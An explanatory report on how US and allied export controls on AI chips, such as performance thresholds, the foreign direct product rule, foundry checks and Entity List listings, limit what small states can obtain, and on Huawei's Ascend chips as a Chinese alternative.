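# Export controls on AI chips and the countries that host them: how US and allied rules decide what a small state can obtain

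## What is controlled, and how many chips a frontier data centre needs

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on who may buy the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, and where those processors may go. The United States introduced the first in October 2022, aimed at China. Successive administrations have since changed the rules several times, and they now reach well beyond China. A data centre operator in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia or Brazil may need US government permission to buy American-designed chips, even if no Chinese company is involved.

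Export controls are a hard constraint for a small state, which can pay for a data centre site and find the electricity but still have to wait for a foreign agency to license the chips. What the state can obtain depends on which chips the rules cover, how the rule-makers count them, and how many it wants.

### The chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The arithmetic this requires is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. An accelerator does many thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Nvidia, a California company, designs the most widely used accelerators, called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips. AMD sells a rival line, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. None of these companies runs its own chip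 factory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the leading designs.

Developers need these chips in very large numbers mainly to train models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how a developer feeds large quantities of data through a model while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Leading developers have raised the computing power used to train their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade.

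The same rule would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a single H100 would need about 3,200 years for a training run of that size. A hundred thousand of them would need about 12 days at full speed. Training seldom gets near full speed, and at 40% of it the run would take about a month. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one site or a few closely linked ones. Serving the finished model to millions of users takes many more chips.

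### The agency and its vocabulary

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State help shape the controls, and the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the latest one.

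The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also move quickly. US law lets it issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comments are collected. Companies complained about the short notice in 2022, and BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The rule of November 2026 took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, according to the dates in the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre takes years to plan and fill, so a host has to expect the rules to change while it builds.

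The EAR apply to three kinds of movement. Sending a server from California to Singapore is an export. Sending it on from Singapore to Jakarta is a re-export. Handing it to another user within Indonesia is an in-country transfer. Each step can need its own permission.

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, often with conditions attached. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations. A seller who meets its terms needs no individual licence, but may have to notify BIS. In October 2023, for example, BIS created an exception with a notification requirement for a small number of high-end gaming chips, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) explained.

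When a seller needs a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has announced for that kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts from refusal and the applicant has to persuade it otherwise. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies weigh each application on its facts. There is also a presumption of approval for destinations that concern BIS less. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China, of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point.

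The EAR also sort countries into lettered groups, and one country can belong to several:

- Country Group A:5 holds about three dozen countries, most of them US allies, that Washington treats as its safest destinations.
- D:1 holds countries that raise national security concerns, such as China, Russia and Kazakhstan.
- D:4 holds countries that raise concerns about missile technology, among them Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.
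- D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo; in January 2025, by the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's list, these included China, Russia and Iran but also Armenia and Cyprus.

The chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS does not control AI chips by brand. It scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP) and sets thresholds on the score. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, printed the formula as part of control entry 3A090:

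$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. That makes two operations, hence the 2. Manufacturers' data sheets already count this way, so in practice one takes the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the number of bits. For an H100 at 16 bits:

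$$989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

At 8 bits the H100 runs twice as fast and the score comes out the same. Where the scores differ, the highest one counts.

The formula uses a chip's ordinary "dense" speed, but manufacturers often advertise its speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros and appears to run twice as fast. Nvidia's specification for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, a type in use at the largest data centres of 2026, lists 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. The dense speed is half that, 360,000 trillion, or 5,000 trillion per chip. Multiplying by 8 gives each chip a TPP of about 40,000, roughly two and a half times that of an H100.

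A data centre chip comes under the strictest part of the entry if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100 exceeds that more than three times over, and even Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is slightly above the line at about 5,000. A second test catches smaller chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. It uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the same strict controls if its density is 5.92 or more. A further band covers somewhat weaker data centre chips:

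| TPP | Performance density | Part of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Where the last row overlaps with the first, the stricter control applies. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both parts unless they reach 4,800. Related entries cover servers and other equipment that contain a controlled chip, so a buyer cannot avoid the controls by ordering complete machines.

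TPP also provides a common unit for data centres that use several types of chip. Adding up the TPP of all the chips in a building and dividing by 15,800 gives its capacity in H100-equivalents. The November 2026 rule on remote access has a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s. Morrison Foerster describe this threshold as an aggregate across linked data centres.

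### The size of a frontier data centre

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company filings. It ranks them by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone. The November update of its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle in Indiana first, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Amazon runs the site for the AI developer Anthropic. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, led the ranking in September and is now second at about 946 MW. The whole city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch expects about four in five of its capacity estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

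Colossus 2 was still the largest by computing capacity in early November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts it at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and $35.8 billion in capital cost. The clusters listed there total about 440,000 chips, all GB200s or their successors, GB300s.

The computing power a frontier data centre needs is also rising fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the leading sites of mid-2024 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and by Epoch AI's count the record has since doubled every seven months. If that pace holds, a site that matches the record when it opens will have less than a tenth of the record computing power two years later.

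Few small states aim that high, but the first cluster at Colossus 2 gives a basis for estimating the power and cost of a smaller order. Its 110,000 GB200s have about 239 MW of IT power and cost about $9.1 billion, or 2.2 kilowatts and a little over $80,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the surrounding equipment. On Epoch's default assumptions, cooling and other losses raise a site's peak demand to between 1.2 and 1.4 times its IT power.

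| GB200 chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | Peak demand of the whole site | Capital cost | Time for a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 2.2 MW | about 3 MW | $80 million | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 22 MW | 26–30 MW | $800 million | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 220 MW | 260–300 MW | $8 billion | 12 days |

The last column again assumes that the chips run at 40% of their rated speed. The costs are scaled down from those of a very large project, and a small buyer would probably pay more per chip.

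The smallest order would fit into an ordinary data centre. It could run existing models for a government or a university system, but it could not train a large one in any useful time. Ten thousand chips could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a few months, though the newest frontier models have probably moved beyond that size. A hundred thousand would have made a record-breaking site in early 2025 but would equal less than a quarter of Colossus 2 today. At full load, a site that size would add about a third to the electricity demand of a country that uses 7 terawatt-hours a year, or 800 MW on average.

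### Chips on its soil, chips its firms own, and a say over who uses them

A government that announces a large AI data centre may want chips on its soil, chips owned by its own firms, or the freedom to decide who uses them. It can easily get one without the others. Epoch AI's records list location, owner and user separately, and the three are often in different countries. At Sines in Portugal, the chips belong to Nscale, a British company, and the user is Microsoft. Hosting them gives Portugal the tax base, some jobs and the load on the grid, but does not guarantee that a Portuguese ministry or start-up can use them.

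A country gains more when a local firm owns the data centre, because the firm earns the rent and keeps the asset. The Emirati company G42 owns Stargate UAE, a site under construction in Abu Dhabi, and the listed user is OpenAI, an American company. Local firms can also use data centres abroad. G42, for example, is listed as a user of one at Lake Mariner, in New York State. A government that only wants computing power for its own hospitals or universities might do well to rent it abroad, though it would then depend on another country's laws and on the landlord.

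Freedom to decide who uses the chips is the hardest of the three to secure. An owner in a third country may still have to turn customers away, because a US licence can set conditions on who uses the chips and US rules now restrict the sale of large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

US rules also treat location and ownership differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) created a licence requirement for chips going to five countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, but exempted US-headquartered companies that meet its reporting terms. Indonesia can therefore host an American company's chips more easily than an Indonesian company can buy its own.

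### The main rules by date

For countries that might host a data centre, these are the measures that matter most:

- **October 2022:** BIS imposes the first controls on AI chips, aimed at China (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022)).
- **October 2023:** BIS extends the licence requirement to many more countries, and to companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operate.
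- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement and limits on volume for most countries.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **May 2026:** BIS issues guidance on enforcing the licence requirement for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau, which it clarified in June in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026).
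- **November 2026:** BIS restricts remote access for Chinese companies, adds five countries to the licence requirement and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

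## How US law follows a chip after it leaves the United States

Suppose a company in Uruguay buys a server for its data centre in Montevideo. Nvidia designed the chips in California, TSMC made them in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese company built them into a server at its factory in Malaysia. Three years later, the Uruguayan company sells the used server to a company in Brazil. US export law applies to both the shipment to Uruguay and the resale to Brazil, even though the server has never been in the United States and both sellers are foreign.

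The law has this reach because it attaches to the item, whoever holds it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists what the agency claims authority over:

- anything located in the United States
- anything of US origin, wherever it is now
- foreign goods in which controlled US parts or software exceed a set share of the value
- certain foreign goods that depend on US technology for their production.

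Such items are "subject to the EAR". Not all of them need a licence, but BIS can require one, now or for a later sale.

### The foreign direct product rule

A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan is a foreign product, so BIS bases its claim to jurisdiction on the US technology used to produce it, under the foreign direct product rule. A direct product is whatever comes immediately from using a technology or a piece of software. The EAR contain several such rules, including ones for Russia and Iran. The one for AI chips, § 734.9(h), combines a test for the product with a test for the destination.

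To meet the product test, the item must appear in control entry 3A090 or in one of the related entries for servers and components, and it must have one of two links to US technology. It may be the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as the programs engineers use to lay out a chip. Or it may come from a factory where at least one essential piece of equipment, such as an American-designed etching machine, is itself a direct product of US technology.

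Hardly any advanced chip falls outside the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because American companies supply most of the world's chip design software and many of the machines in every leading factory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) called it "extremely challenging" to make a chip that exceeds the control thresholds without US technology, software and tools. If a French or Indian company designed an AI chip without any American partner, the chip would still be subject to the EAR once TSMC had made it.

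The destination test excludes almost nothing, because a chip meets it if the seller knows that the chip, or a computer or other listed equipment that will contain it, is going anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope while rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Uruguay is not on the list of countries to which exports need a licence, but the chips in Montevideo remain subject to the EAR. BIS could therefore add Uruguay to the list, as it added Brazil in November, without first extending its authority to those chips.

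A server maker seldom knows which machines a chip factory used. The EAR therefore include a model certificate in which a supplier can state whether its product falls under these rules. BIS expects the certificate to help buyers but does not accept it as their only check.

### US parts in a foreign machine

Under a separate rule, a foreign-made machine that contains American parts stays outside US law if its controlled US content is small enough for BIS to treat as *de minimis*. The limit is 25% of the machine's value for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. A German machine worth $200,000 with $40,000 of controlled US parts has a US share of 20%, so its maker could usually send it to Kenya without regard to the EAR, but not to Iran. Some sensitive items have no *de minimis* limit, so any amount of controlled US content brings the machine under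 the EAR.

The 25% rule does little to help the owner of an AI server. Accelerators usually make up most of a server's value, so if they are of US origin, the US share would be well over 25%. The rule also counts only US-origin parts, whereas § 734.9(h) depends on the technology used in production, so a chip made in Taiwan can still fall under § 734.9(h) even if the server around it contains few American parts.

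The November 2026 rule gives data centres no *de minimis* relief from its new control on supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster describe the effect as "see-through" because the control still covers a US-origin chip after a manufacturer has built it into a foreign machine.

### One server, four countries

Under the rules in force since 19 November 2026, the server's moves look like this:

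| Move | Legal term | Licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's chips go from Taiwan to the server factory in Malaysia | Re-export | Yes, unless the exception for manufacturing applies |
| The finished server goes from Malaysia to its buyer in Uruguay | Re-export | None based on the destination |
| The buyer hands the server to another company in Uruguay | In-country transfer | Yes, if the new user has a Chinese parent |
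| The server goes from Uruguay to a company in Brazil | Re-export | Yes, unless the new owner or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files the required reports |

The manufacturing exception allows private companies to receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store such equipment. Companies in D:5 countries or Macau, or with a parent company there, cannot use it. BIS must also trust the chip's designer, as it does Nvidia.

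A change in the server's use or user counts as an in-country transfer, even if the server never leaves its rack in Montevideo. Passing through another country does not change a shipment's destination. If the Uruguayan company sold the server to a buyer in Paraguay and sent it by road through Brazil, US law would treat the sale as a re-export to Paraguay.

The duty to obtain a licence passes with the server. The Uruguayan company becomes the re-exporter when it sells the server to Brazil, even if it has never dealt with Nvidia or BIS. A change of customers can likewise bring an existing installation under the data centre control. According to Morrison Foerster, it makes no difference whether the current holder took part in the original purchase.

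### What a seller has to know

Much of a seller's liability depends on "knowledge", which the EAR define to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A seller that suspects a buyer is a front for someone else therefore cannot protect itself by not asking questions.

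BIS publishes warning signs called red flags. Suppose the Brazilian buyer offers far more than the used server is worth and gives a freight company's warehouse as the final address. Both signs appear in a customer questionnaire that BIS wrote for chip factories. A seller who sees a red flag has to investigate it and, if doubt remains, should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

The agency can also settle the question of knowledge by notifying an individual company that a particular foreign-made item is subject to the EAR and needs a licence. The notice can be oral, as long as written notice follows within two working days. A company that receives no notice must still work out for itself whether it needs a licence.

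### The Entity List, and what a company can lose

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence to send them the items specified in their entry, which often means everything subject to the EAR. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on the list. BIS says the committee adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

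Footnotes in the Entity List extend the foreign direct product rule for some of the companies on it. A foreign-made chip too weak to fall under 3A090 can still require a licence if the seller knows that one of these companies is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. In October 2023 BIS applied such a footnote to 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips. Companies in third countries can also be listed. Two of the 16 entities that BIS added in a January 2025 action on chip factories were in Singapore.

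A data centre operator may also face restrictions because of its shareholders. A rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. BIS soon suspended the rule, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Unless BIS extends it again, the restrictions will then apply to some companies that have never been on the list.

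Breaking the rules can also bring fines and, for wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million after BIS accused it of selling foreign-made drives to the Chinese company Huawei in breach of a foreign direct product rule. Seagate had a large American business to protect, and a fine is harder to collect from a company with no assets in the United States. But BIS can still cut off that company's supplies by adding it to the Entity List, which requires no foreign court. A data centre operator on the list would struggle to get new accelerators, spare parts or US software, and the loss would be worse for a chip factory that runs on American machines.

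Governments that tolerate evasion of the controls may also face consequences. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that these could include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export control system. A host state therefore has reason to police its data centres even if it has no export controls of its own.

### When a small state designs its own chip

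A country might design its own chips to avoid depending on Nvidia. Unless it also has an advanced factory, it will have to send the design to a foundry, a company such as TSMC or Samsung that makes chips for others. Another company may then package the chip, which means mounting one or more bare pieces of silicon in a finished component. Either step can bring the chip under US control.

A foundry has to know whether a customer's chip exceeds the control thresholds, and it used to rely largely on what the customer told it. BIS found that contracts could bar foundries from examining a design, and that a chip's performance can be hard to determine even from the design file. In October 2023 the agency named a warning sign for foundries to look for, which was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. That transistor count turned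 out to be too high. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. At the same ratio, a chip with 50 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 9,900, about twice the main threshold of 4,800. A customer could also stay below the transistor count by ordering smaller pieces of silicon and having a packager combine them.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 put the burden of proof on the other side. It applies to advanced logic chips, roughly those from manufacturing processes of the "16/14-nanometre" generation or newer. Foundries and packagers must presume that such a chip is a data centre chip under the strictest part of 3A090. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

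- **A trusted designer.** BIS has approved the company that designed the chip, or the company qualifies as "authorised".
- **The foundry's own check.** The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved packager's check.** A packaging company on BIS's list confirms the same thing.

BIS chose these tests because a foundry knows which process it is using, and a transistor count is easier to verify than speed. But a low count does not prove that a chip falls below the thresholds. At the H100's ratio of performance to transistors, a chip with just under 30 billion transistors would score about 5,900.

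The first list of approved designers had 33 names, most of them American and the rest European, Japanese or Taiwanese. The list of packagers had 24, including one in Malaysia and one in Brazil. A designer could count as authorised if it was headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in the friendly groups A:1 and A:5, had no links to a D:5 country or Macau, and agreed to supply information that the foundry would report to BIS. Since 13 April 2026, a designer must also have applied for full approval, and its authorised status expires 180 days after it applies.

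Smaller designers without approval mostly relied on the transistor checks, according to the Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The November 2026 rule made both checks unavailable to any designer that is located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. 이 says the rule targets Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia that split a design into pieces below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

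The amendment also affects designers that have nothing to do with China or AI. A Malaysian start-up, for example, might design a camera chip with 5 billion transistors, made on a 7-nanometre process. Until November, TSMC could package the chip, confirm the transistor count and ship it. Now TSMC must presume that it is an AI chip, and needs a licence to send it to Malaysia unless BIS has approved the start-up. Malaysia is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5, so a Malaysian company cannot become an authorised designer in the meantime.

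Approval may be slow for a new company because the reviewing officials consider an applicant's compliance record and its history of buying advanced chips, and a start-up has little of either. A company with its headquarters in a D:5 country cannot apply, and in January 2025 that group included Cambodia and Cyprus. An unsuccessful applicant can still seek licences for individual orders or redesign its chip for an older process. A designer in Uruguay, by contrast, can still use the transistor checks.

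Foundries are already acting on the change. A day after the rule took effect, The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC would halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes. TSMC said it would comply with the regulations where they applied.

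### The dispute over extraterritorial control

The main legal objection to applying US law abroad is that a state's authority normally covers only its own territory and nationals. When a Uruguayan company sells a Taiwanese-made server to a Brazilian one, the sale takes place outside the United States and neither company is American. Western European governments made this argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration barred European companies from supplying the Soviet Union with gas pipeline equipment based on US technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality. Britain ordered several companies not to comply with the ban, and a Dutch court ordered a US-owned company in the Netherlands to deliver its goods. Washington lifted the ban that November.

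Host governments also object that the rules bind their companies, though the governments have no vote on them and may get only a few days' notice of a change. Chinese rules in place since 2021 can forbid compliance with foreign sanctions, so a company can face contradictory orders. Under the EAR, when US law and a foreign law conflict, obeying one does not excuse a breach of the other.

The US government's domestic authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction". The government argues that controls limited to the first shipment would be easy to evade. When BIS announced the November rule, it said it wanted to stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. BIS may also carry out investigations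 and checks abroad, but under the Export Administration Regulations, its officials are to respect the host country's law "to the extent possible".

BIS has accepted some limits. In 2009 it concluded that supplying computing power over a network is not in itself subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that position by regulating the supply and transfer of the chips on which the service runs.

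An American statute cannot settle a question of international law. A better argument for the United States is the principle that a state may act against conduct abroad that threatens its security, although lawyers disagree about how far this principle extends. The argument is much stronger for a large cluster of chips that trains models for a foreign army than for a Malaysian camera chip.

Winning the legal argument would probably change little for a small state. The Europeans of 1982 had their own factories and a market that American companies needed. Uruguay could pass a law forbidding its companies to obey the EAR, but it could not make TSMC or a server maker ship to them. Singapore, which has far more to bargain with, responded cautiously to the November rule. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government said it was discussing the details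 with US authorities and did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws.

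## Allied export controls and the option of Chinese chips

A US licence requirement limits what a host country can obtain only if that country cannot buy comparable chips elsewhere. The other possible sellers are companies in US-allied countries and in China.

Buying from allied companies gives a country little independence from US export controls. AI accelerators from the South Korean start-ups Rebellions and FuriosaAI, for example, are subject to the EAR just as Nvidia's are. Allied governments also have their own export laws. These seldom stop a country like Uruguay from buying a server, and affect it mainly by limiting what Chinese companies can make, and therefore what they could sell it instead.

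### What allied governments control

Most allied control lists start from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control. Changes to its list need consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block them. Governments that wanted new controls on chip technology have therefore mostly adopted them in national law.

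The Dutch controls matter most because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. In September 2023 it also began to require export licences for the more advanced machines of the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV), and a year later it added two older DUV models. The US government had already been restricting those two through the American parts in them, so the main change for ASML was that it now applied to the Dutch government for a licence.

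Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon supply much of the other equipment in a chip factory. Since July 2023, Japan has required licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, with an easier procedure for exports to friendly countries.

Dutch and Japanese controls supplement US law. BIS can claim authority over many of the chipmaking machines these countries export, but it can enforce a ban against ASML or Tokyo Electron far more easily with help from their own governments. When BIS extended its rules on foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. The controls greatly limit Chinese chips. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to use DUV machines, and Epoch AI expects it to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade. SMIC's best mass-production process fits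 about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

South Korea mostly follows the American rules. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory in AI chips. Korean law restricts the transfer of advanced memory technology abroad, but the ban on selling the finished memory to China came from BIS in December 2024, under the foreign direct product rule. Chinese companies anticipated the ban and, by Epoch's account, had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before it took effect.

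In May 2020 the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced limits on Huawei's use of US technology to design and make chips abroad, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Taiwan's government added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers five years later, in June 2025, along with about 600 other names. Taiwanese companies now need a permit from Taipei to export listed high-tech goods to these buyers. The US rule had not been enough by itself. According to Epoch, a teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found silicon from TSMC and memory from Korea.

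Taiwan can also use its export law for its own purposes. In September 2025 it announced a permit requirement for 47 chip products going to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office in Pretoria. It suspended the measure within days, after South Africa asked for talks. A host that quarrels with Taiwan could therefore lose access to chips even if the United States does not object.

The European Union has a common list of dual-use goods, and its member states issue the licences. Britain has a similar list, to which it added quantum computers and some chip technologies in 2024. At the end of 2025, neither list had a counterpart to the US thresholds for AI chips. Both cover very powerful computers, but they measure their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for simulating weather or weapons and hardly at all for AI. A German company that sells a used AI server to Kenya may have to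 check German law as well as the EAR, and a German licence would not replace a US one.

### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

China is the only country with a large supply of AI chips whose makers sell them without US permission. Its leading designer is Huawei, a telecommunications company that has been on the US Entity List since 2019. The current generation of Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators is the 950, which comes in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, which has faster memory.

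The 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch. That gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100. Its predecessor, the 910C, has a higher TPP of about 12,000, because Huawei shrank the silicon in the 950DT so that SMIC could make it with fewer defects. The 950DT has faster memory than the 910C, though, and is more competitive at inference (running a finished model), where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000, half that of Nvidia's B300. At that price the two would offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much computing.

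Chinese developers now rely on Huawei's Ascend chips for inference. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training on Ascend is harder. Epoch reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train an earlier model on the chips, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reported that a Huawei-led team has since carried out the later stages of training for a very large DeepSeek model on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. A small state that only wants to run existing models could use Ascend chips, though it would need engineers who know Huawei's less mature software.

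A host that used Chinese chips would also need more electricity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it runs about 113,000 Ascend chips, mostly 910Cs, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the upper figure is a small fraction of the 1.1 million at Colossus 2. The site's four buildings have 286 MW of IT power, and three of them are running. If those three have three-quarters of the power, the site gets about 380 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, against about 1,160 at Colossus 2, so a host with a similar data centre would need about three times as much power for the same computing.

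Huawei's biggest handicap is production volume. Epoch estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, which is 23 million H100-equivalents, or 6% at the most favourable end of the estimates. Half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which use no HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, which use up the foreign memory Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 320,000 are 950DTs, and a quarter of those use smuggled memory.

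The next table shows how many 950DTs would match the three sizes of data centre considered earlier.

| Order in GB200 chips | H100-equivalents | 950DTs needed | Share of Epoch's estimate of 950DT output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 156% |

Chinese customers are ahead in the queue for Huawei's chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. On Epoch's estimate, that is half of a year's supply. Huawei had also just raised the chip's price by 60%. In October, Luo Xia's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reported that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, had said that Ascend output was still far from meeting demand in China and that the company had no plans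 for a full expansion abroad.

### Exports so far

Huawei has been offering Ascend chips abroad since at least 2025, with little success. In July 2025 it was offering its older 910B to buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia, in quantities of a few thousand at most, but none had signed. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Huawei was keeping the better 910C for Chinese customers and offering foreigners only remote access to it. Interest was muted in the United Arab Emirates, according to Kaohoon International's *Huawei to Dominate AI Chip Markets in SEA and Middle East*, and Gulf companies that want Nvidia's chips have had to promise Washington to keep Huawei equipment out.

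Malaysia's government distanced itself from the best-known deal to export Chinese AI chips within a day of announcing it. On 19 May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said that Malaysia would be the first country to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China's AI Reach* (2025) reports that Teo's office then withdrew the remarks without explanation and that officials said the project was private.

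Developing Telecoms reported that a company called Skyvast ran the new cloud service on only eight Ascend chips, and that the 3,000 chips were part of a plan by Skyvast and a Chinese partner. Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Both accounts could be true if the eight chips came through a reseller.

The most concrete offer since then is Huawei's bid to build a government data centre in Egypt. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* reports that the bid, which was under way in August 2026, included 2,008 chips, of which 1,408 would be from the 950 series for training and 600 would be either 950s or older 910Bs for inference. Even if all of them were 950s, they would have about as much computing power as six Nvidia racks of 72 GB200s each. The data centre would serve Egypt's military, surveillance and other public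 services, according to Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026). The deal would be the first confirmed export of Huawei's Ascend chips, but Egypt had not announced a winner when the bid became public.

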